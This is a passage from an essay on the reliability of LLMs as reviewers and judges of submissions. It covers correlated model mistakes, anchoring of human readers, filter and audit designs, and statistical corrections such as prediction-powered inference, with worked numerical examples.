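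In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated 150 ICLR papers, and the correlations between their rankings ran from 0.15 to 0.66. Four of the six rated at least 80% of the papers "weak accept" or better, while the other two gave those ratings to no more than 17%. This leaves more room for a varied panel than the sentence-pair results suggest. But disagreement is only useful if each model's ratings reflect something real about the papers, since two models that scored at random would disagree even more.

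*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLMs with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. On essays by English learners, these judges agreed with one another more than with human raters, averaging 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that gap arose because the judges were all harsher than the raters, which wouldn't affect a ranking. Across all the tasks in the study, though, the LLMs repeated 96% of Jev's most confident mistakes despite its different design, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time.

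Written criticisms show a similar pattern. When Kim and colleagues tested models on Nature-family papers, the models made the same points as each other far more often than people did. On the subjective criteria in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the agreement between models came from patterns that people didn't share.

Even so, averaging clearly helped in the essay contest. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, but philosophybear found that their judgments differed noticeably. Opus rated essays with odd premises or unusual forms more favorably than Haiku did, and those two features together correlated at 0.62 with the gap between the models' ratings. Readers agreed more with Haiku about unusual forms and more with Opus about odd premises, so averaging could offset errors from each model.

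This fits the table, where the second judge adds the most. For example, if two models each correlate at 0.68 with readers and at 0.6 with each other, their average will correlate with readers at 0.76, the figure philosophybear got. Ten such models would reach only about 0.85. philosophybear suggests adding models from other companies, which is worth trying, but each one will probably help less than Opus did.

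### What agreement among models is evidence of

Agreement among models is some evidence that their answer is right. Kohli's nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% when at least one model gave a different answer. But unanimity does not make an answer nearly certain. About one in 11 of the unanimous answers was wrong, whereas the rate would have been about one in 5,000 if the nine models had been independent.

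Models can also agree on a standard that experts would dispute. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used models from four companies to judge whether chatbots had been suitably cautious when half of the user's last message was deleted. Of 50 answers, the models each approved between 66% and 84%, while one independent clinician approved 52% and another 70%. Averaging the models' judgments can't settle which clinician was right. A hospital that trusts the stricter one would find all four models too lenient, and averaging can't remove a leniency they all share.

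If five models all put a story near the bottom, the editor can be fairly confident that a sixth would too. Their agreement is weaker evidence of what a human reader would think, and the editor can find out how much weaker only by comparing the models' past judgments with people's.

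## What the remaining human review can and cannot catch

Almost nobody who wants to use model scores would remove people altogether. King and Worthington leave the editor in charge, and Gong and colleagues propose only triage, in which the editor decides quickly on some submissions and sends the rest to full human review. But an editor who can pay for only a few hundred human readings has to choose which submissions get them, and that choice determines which of the model's mistakes anyone will notice.

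| What people do | What they can catch | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every submission with the model's score in view | Scores that look wrong to them | Wrong scores that they come to accept |
| Read only what the model passes | Weak submissions that it passed | Good submissions that it rejected |
| Take the cases where the model is unsure | Mistakes on doubtful cases | Mistakes that it made with confidence |
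| Re-judge a random audit sample of its decisions | Roughly how often it goes wrong | Which of the other decisions are wrong |

### Seeing the model's score first

Seeing the model's score before making a judgment can pull readers' judgments towards it, even if they still read everything. This effect is called anchoring. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

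An editor may trust their own taste in short stories more than a junior radiologist trusts their own eye, so a model's score could influence the editor less. Most of the reviewers and committee members who answered AAAI's survey said the AI review hadn't changed their evaluation, though a reader can move towards a score without noticing.

Some movement towards the model is reasonable. Suppose three readers would have given a story 4, 5 and 6, the model gives it 9, and each reader moves a quarter of the way to the model's score. Their mean becomes 6, the same as if the model were a fourth reader with an equal vote. But the editor doesn't know this has happened, and if they then average in the model's 9 as a fourth score, the model gets 44% of the weight instead of 25%.

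Anchoring also spoils any later test of the model. Suppose the readers' and the model's scores all have the same spread, and any two sets of scores correlate at 0.2. If each reader then moves a quarter of the way toward the model's scores, the readers correlate with one another at 0.36 and with the model at 0.48. The model now seems to agree with the readers better than they agree with one another, and it could pass a replacement test that it would otherwise have failed.

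The obvious remedy is for readers to record their own scores before they see the model's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI suggestion, including one that asked for their own answer first. Together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, although people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The herding trial by Stelmakh and colleagues is also encouraging. After reviewers had written their own reviews of a conference paper, the trial varied whether a favourable or an unfavourable reviewer opened the discussion, and found no evidence that this affected the decision.

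Recording readers' scores before they see the model's also lets the editor see who changed their score. If a reader changes a 4 to a 7 after seeing the model's 8, the editor can ask why. The reader may have missed something in the text, which is a good reason to change. If the reader has no reason, the editor can keep the 4.

Judging first doesn't help when the reader and the model make the same mistake, and it does little about what readers skip because they think the model has covered it. The peer-review newsletter Scalene (2025) describes an AI checker that looks for objective mistakes in AI conference papers. About 83% of the mistakes the checker reported were real, but it found only 60% of the errors its developers had planted. A reviewer who takes a clean report to mean that the mathematics is fine could therefore miss many errors.

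People with AI help usually do better than people alone, but that improvement means little if the model was already better than they were. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An editor who shows readers the score shouldn't assume that they will rely on it only when it is right.

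### NEJM AI's Fast Track

In a November 2025 editorial, the medical journal NEJM AI described its accelerated process, in which people and models review selected papers within seven days. The models assist the human reviewers instead of replacing them. Scalene, whose author is openly optimistic about AI reviewing, contrasts the seven-day review with waits of five months for an editorial decision. It also praises the editors for using the latest models and comparing them with human experts.

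The journal also published its prompts, the models' responses and the successive versions in an appendix. An outsider can therefore run the same prompts on a newer model or notice that the prompts omit something important.

Reaching decisions in seven days shows that the process is fast, but not that its decisions are good. The papers were also selected, so even excellent results on them wouldn't show how well the process would handle ordinary submissions. Showing that the models improve decisions would require a comparison like the two-committee experiments at NeurIPS, with the models helping only one committee.

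The journal's interest in AI reviewing will probably grow. In *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, Kohane, of NEJM AI and Harvard Medical School, writes that AI will produce better reviews than a large majority of current reviewers. If so, journals will be tempted to save human reading for papers that look promising.

### Reading only what the model passes

An editor might have the model cut 1,000 submissions to 200, then have three people read each of those and choose 50. The table shows what would happen if a single reader's reliability is 0.2 and the model's errors are unrelated to the readers'. "Best" again means best by the readers' shared signal. The weaker model's scores correlate at 0.15 with a single reader's, the figure Baumann and colleagues found for research papers.

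| Filter | Best 50 that reach the readers | Best 50 that win a place | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | about 18 | about 1,900 |
| Model worth two readers | about 33 | about 20 | about 390 |
| Weaker model | about 22 | about 15 | about 390 |

The middle row strongly supports filtering. The editor gets a slightly better list with a fifth of the reading, because a submission has to pass both the model and the readers. The result in the bottom row is worse than having no filter, though an editor short of money might still accept it.

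The editor can't easily tell which row they are in, because the readers never see the stories the model rejected. With either model, the readers see 200 submissions, argue over some of them and fill all 50 places. The better model removes 17 of the best 50 before anyone reads them, and the weaker one removes 28.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) shows how badly a filter can fail to identify top papers. Five open models sorted 200 transplantation papers, 50 from each quarter of a journal ranking, into those quarters. Each model went through the papers three times. Mistral, the best at finding top-quarter papers, identified between 38% and 52% of them. It put about 27% of all papers in the top quarter, so picking the same number at random would have found about 27% of the papers that belonged there. Gemma 2 never put a paper in the top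 quarter.

The models came within one quarter of the right answer 76–84% of the time, but always answering "second quarter" would score 75%. An editor who passed only the papers Mistral placed in the top quarter would lose roughly half of the best ones. An editor who rejected only those it placed in the bottom quarter would reject nothing, because Mistral placed none there. According to the study, these models have some value for preliminary triage under human supervision, which seems generous given those results. The models were small and are now old, and journal rank is a rough guide to a paper's quality, but an editor should still check that a filter uses the whole scale before relying on it.

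The best time to look for wrongly rejected work is before the filter goes live, using a past round in which people read everything. According to Scalene, UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder, gave a team led by Thelwall data on nearly 2,000 grant applications to see whether AI tools can predict reviewers' scores and funding recommendations. The data makes such a test possible because every application the model would have rejected comes with a human verdict. The test is limited because future applicants, unlike these, will be writing for a model.

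Appeals can reveal some mistakes later. *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes a workflow in which a model trained for a particular journal acts as the frontline reviewer, people oversee it, and authors can see and contest its evaluations. This would help an author whose paper the model misread. But having few appeals doesn't mean there were few mistakes, because the authors who appeal are the confident and persistent ones, and few would appeal a form letter that gave no reasons.

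### Handing people the uncertain cases

A filter sends human reviewers the submissions with the highest scores. The editor could instead send them the submissions for which the model spreads its probabilities across several tiers. The editor would accept the model's answer when it puts 97% on one tier, but let reviewers decide when it puts 40% on one tier and 35% on another.

Gong and colleagues tested this with the fine-tuned models that, in management, had matched journal tiers better than experts did. In each of eight social sciences, they took the 10% of pitches on which a model was most confident. On those pitches, the models matched the journal's tier 94.6% of the time on average, ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. The figures for single fields are rough because 10% is only 20 pitches per field, or 12 in management.

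At that level of confidence, people would still have to judge 900 of the editor's 1,000 submissions. The editor would save about 190 hours of reading, a worthwhile but modest gain. In psychology, one model was right on every pitch in its most confident 30%, so models could judge a larger share of submissions in some fields. In political science, two of the three models were right only about 80% of the time on their most confident 10–15%.

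The method needs a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5.5 chose the right tier 32.4% of the time but was about 95% confident in its answers, an average gap of about 63 percentage points. The human experts' confidence didn't help identify errors either, because they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Even the 94.6% would probably change with ordinary submissions. A quarter of the test pitches came from the top tier, but an editor with 50 places for 1,000 submissions is looking for the top 5%. If a confident "top tier" verdict is right 94.6% of the time when a quarter of the pitches are top-tier, equally strong evidence would make it right only about 73% of the time when one in 20 is. Confident rejections would become safer, because there are fewer good submissions to reject by mistake. The editor could reasonably reject some submissions on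 the model's confident verdict alone, while having people read everything the model recommends accepting.

People may not improve the results on the cases where the model is uncertain. The best management model was right on 59.2% of all pitches. Even if it got every one of its most confident tenth right, it must have been right on about 55% of the others. A majority of experts was right on 41.6% of the pitches where their vote didn't tie. If they did no better on the uncertain pitches, handing those over would make the results worse. Accuracy here is measured against journal tier, which the model was trained on, so this measure favors the model. An editor who hands cases to people must believe that they can see something that journal rank leaves out.

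Experts may well see something the models miss. On the 89 pitches where the experts' vote didn't tie, an editor who always knew whether to trust the experts or a pair of fine-tuned models would have been right 77.5% of the time, much more often than the experts or the models alone. Real editors don't know which to trust, and on 20 of the 89 pitches the experts and the models were both wrong.

Under this arrangement, human reviewers never see the model's confident mistakes. If the model decides 100 submissions and is right on 94.6% of them, about five verdicts are wrong. Reassuringly, all four fine-tuned models in the management test agreed on 14 of the 30 top-tier pitches and were right every time, so they never unanimously placed a top-tier pitch too low. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 19%, and a very unusual submission would be a harder test.

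Sending confident verdicts to a second model probably won't help much, because models tend to repeat one another's most confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch, who found this pattern, also simulated a cascade, in which a cheap model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger model. The cascade beat the best single model by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they used the human labels to choose the confidence threshold. It saved money, but someone still has to review confident cases to find the confident mistakes.

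### Re-reading a random sample

Suppose the model rejects 800 submissions. The editor gives a random 100 of them to people who don't know the model's scores, and they find none worth selecting. The editor would naturally conclude that the model is working well.

If a share *p* of the rejected submissions were good, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be about (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. So if the sample contains no good submissions, up to about 3% of the 800 rejected, or 24, could still be good at 95% confidence. The exact limit is 22, because the sample is an eighth of the 800. Those 22 submissions would fill nearly half the list of an editor with 50 places.

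The next table gives the exact limits for audits of different sizes, all of which found nothing.

| Rejected submissions re-read | Good ones that could remain | Hours for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | about 32 |
| 100 | 22 | about 64 |
| 200 | 10 | about 130 |
| 400 | 4 | about 260 |

These limits apply to the number of submissions that the audit's readers would have selected. They are less informative about the submissions that are best by the shared signal, because an audit has all the noise of an ordinary panel. Using three readers per submission would reduce the noise but triple the hours.

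A disagreement in the audit doesn't prove that the model was wrong. King and Worthington cite two recent comparisons of human and AI reviews with conflicting results. In one, covering 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were by AI, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. When a reader loves a story that the model rejected, the editor should get another opinion before concluding that either was wrong.

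An audit finds more mistakes per hour if the editor samples more heavily just below the cutoff. If a model worth two readers passes its top 200, it misses about 17 of the best 50, and about 10 of those will be among the next 200. But the editor should still sample some from the bottom of the ranking, because that is where a model would put a brilliant story of a kind it consistently scores low. To estimate the total number of misses, the editor then has to weight each group to account for the different sampling rates.

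If the audit of 100 turns up two good submissions, the editor can rescue those two. The best estimate is then that the 800 contained about 16, so about 14 are still in the unread 700. The editor knows that the filter is losing good work, but not which submissions to read next.

### Correcting an average

An audit is much better at correcting an overall figure than at finding individual mistakes. Suppose a funder wants to know what average score people would give this year's 1,000 proposals, to compare it with last year's. The model's average is 6.4, and people have scored a random 100 of the proposals. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two:

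corrected average = model's average over all items + average of (human score − model score) in the audit sample

If the model's average score for all the proposals is 6.4, and people scored the audited ones 0.9 points lower on average than the model did, the corrected average is 5.5. The correction works however biased the model is, because a random sample shows the same bias, on average, as the full set. It requires that the sample is random and that the model hasn't learned from the audit scores.

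Strictly, the formula takes the model's average over the items that people haven't scored. With *N* of those and *n* audited items, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*²gap / *n* + *s*²model / *N*)

Here *s*²gap is the variance of the human-minus-model gap, and *s*²model is the variance of the model's scores. If human scores have a standard deviation of 2, model scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two correlate at 0.5, the variance of the gap is 4 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 1, or 3. With 100 audited proposals and 900 others, the margin is about ±0.35. The 100 human scores alone would give ±0.39, so the 900 model scores slightly narrow the margin.

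A poor model can make the funder's estimate worse than one based on the human scores alone. If the model's scores vary as much as the human scores but correlate with them at only 0.2, the margin grows to ±0.51. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the model's scores according to how well they predict the human scores.

The formula also fails for the editor's clean audit of rejected submissions. The model and the readers both rejected all 100, so every gap is zero and the margin comes out as ±0. That would mean the other 700 certainly included no good submissions. The right figure here is the exact limit of 22.

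Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labelling such corrections can save. If the model's scores correlate with human scores at *ρ*, combining the two can match the precision of at most 1 / (1 − *ρ*²) times as many human scores alone. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 human scores combined with model scores can be as precise as at most 133 human scores alone. At 0.8 the maximum is about 280, and at 0.9 it is about 530. Adding more model scores can't raise these limits. For yes-or-no scores, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can exceed them if people score a simple random sample.

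Dorner and colleagues' best-known result concerns an LLM judge that marks another model's answers right or wrong. If the judge is no more accurate at marking than the other model is at answering, *ρ*² can't exceed one half, so using the judge can save at most half of the human labels. In their experiments, the savings usually stayed below that limit even when the judge was somewhat stronger, and clearly exceeded it only when leading models judged a much weaker one. They expect larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Smarter sampling might also help a little.

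The same theorem applies to a panel's accept-or-reject decisions, because it doesn't matter which answer we call "right". The limit of one half holds when a model agrees with the panel no more often than someone who rejects everything. With 50 places for 1,000 submissions, rejecting everything agrees with the panel 95% of the time. A good model that accepts 50 submissions, including 25 of the panel's choices, also agrees 95% of the time, because it makes 25 wrong acceptances and 25 wrong rejections. Its verdicts correlate with the panel's at about 0.47, so 100 human verdicts combined with the model's would be as informative as about 129 human verdicts alone.

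High agreement with the panel doesn't guarantee that a model will save any labels. A model that accepted 50 submissions at random would agree with the panel about 90% of the time but save none.

For choosing work, a correct average isn't enough anyway. Suppose a model and a panel score four stories as follows.

| Story | Model | Panel | Model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 7 |
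| B | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The model scores the stories one point too high on average. Subtracting one point from every score corrects the average but leaves the order unchanged, so the model still ranks story A first, while the panel's favourite is B.

An editor can do slightly better by correcting the model's scores separately for each group of stories. Suppose the audit includes ten experimental stories, and the readers scored them 1.5 points higher on average than the model did. Adding 1.5 to every experimental story would move some of them above conventional ones. But if the gaps vary from story to story as much as they did in the funder's example, ten stories are enough to estimate the correction only to within about 1.1 points either way. The correction would also raise dull and brilliant experimental stories equally, so the editor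 would still need someone to read them to tell which are which.
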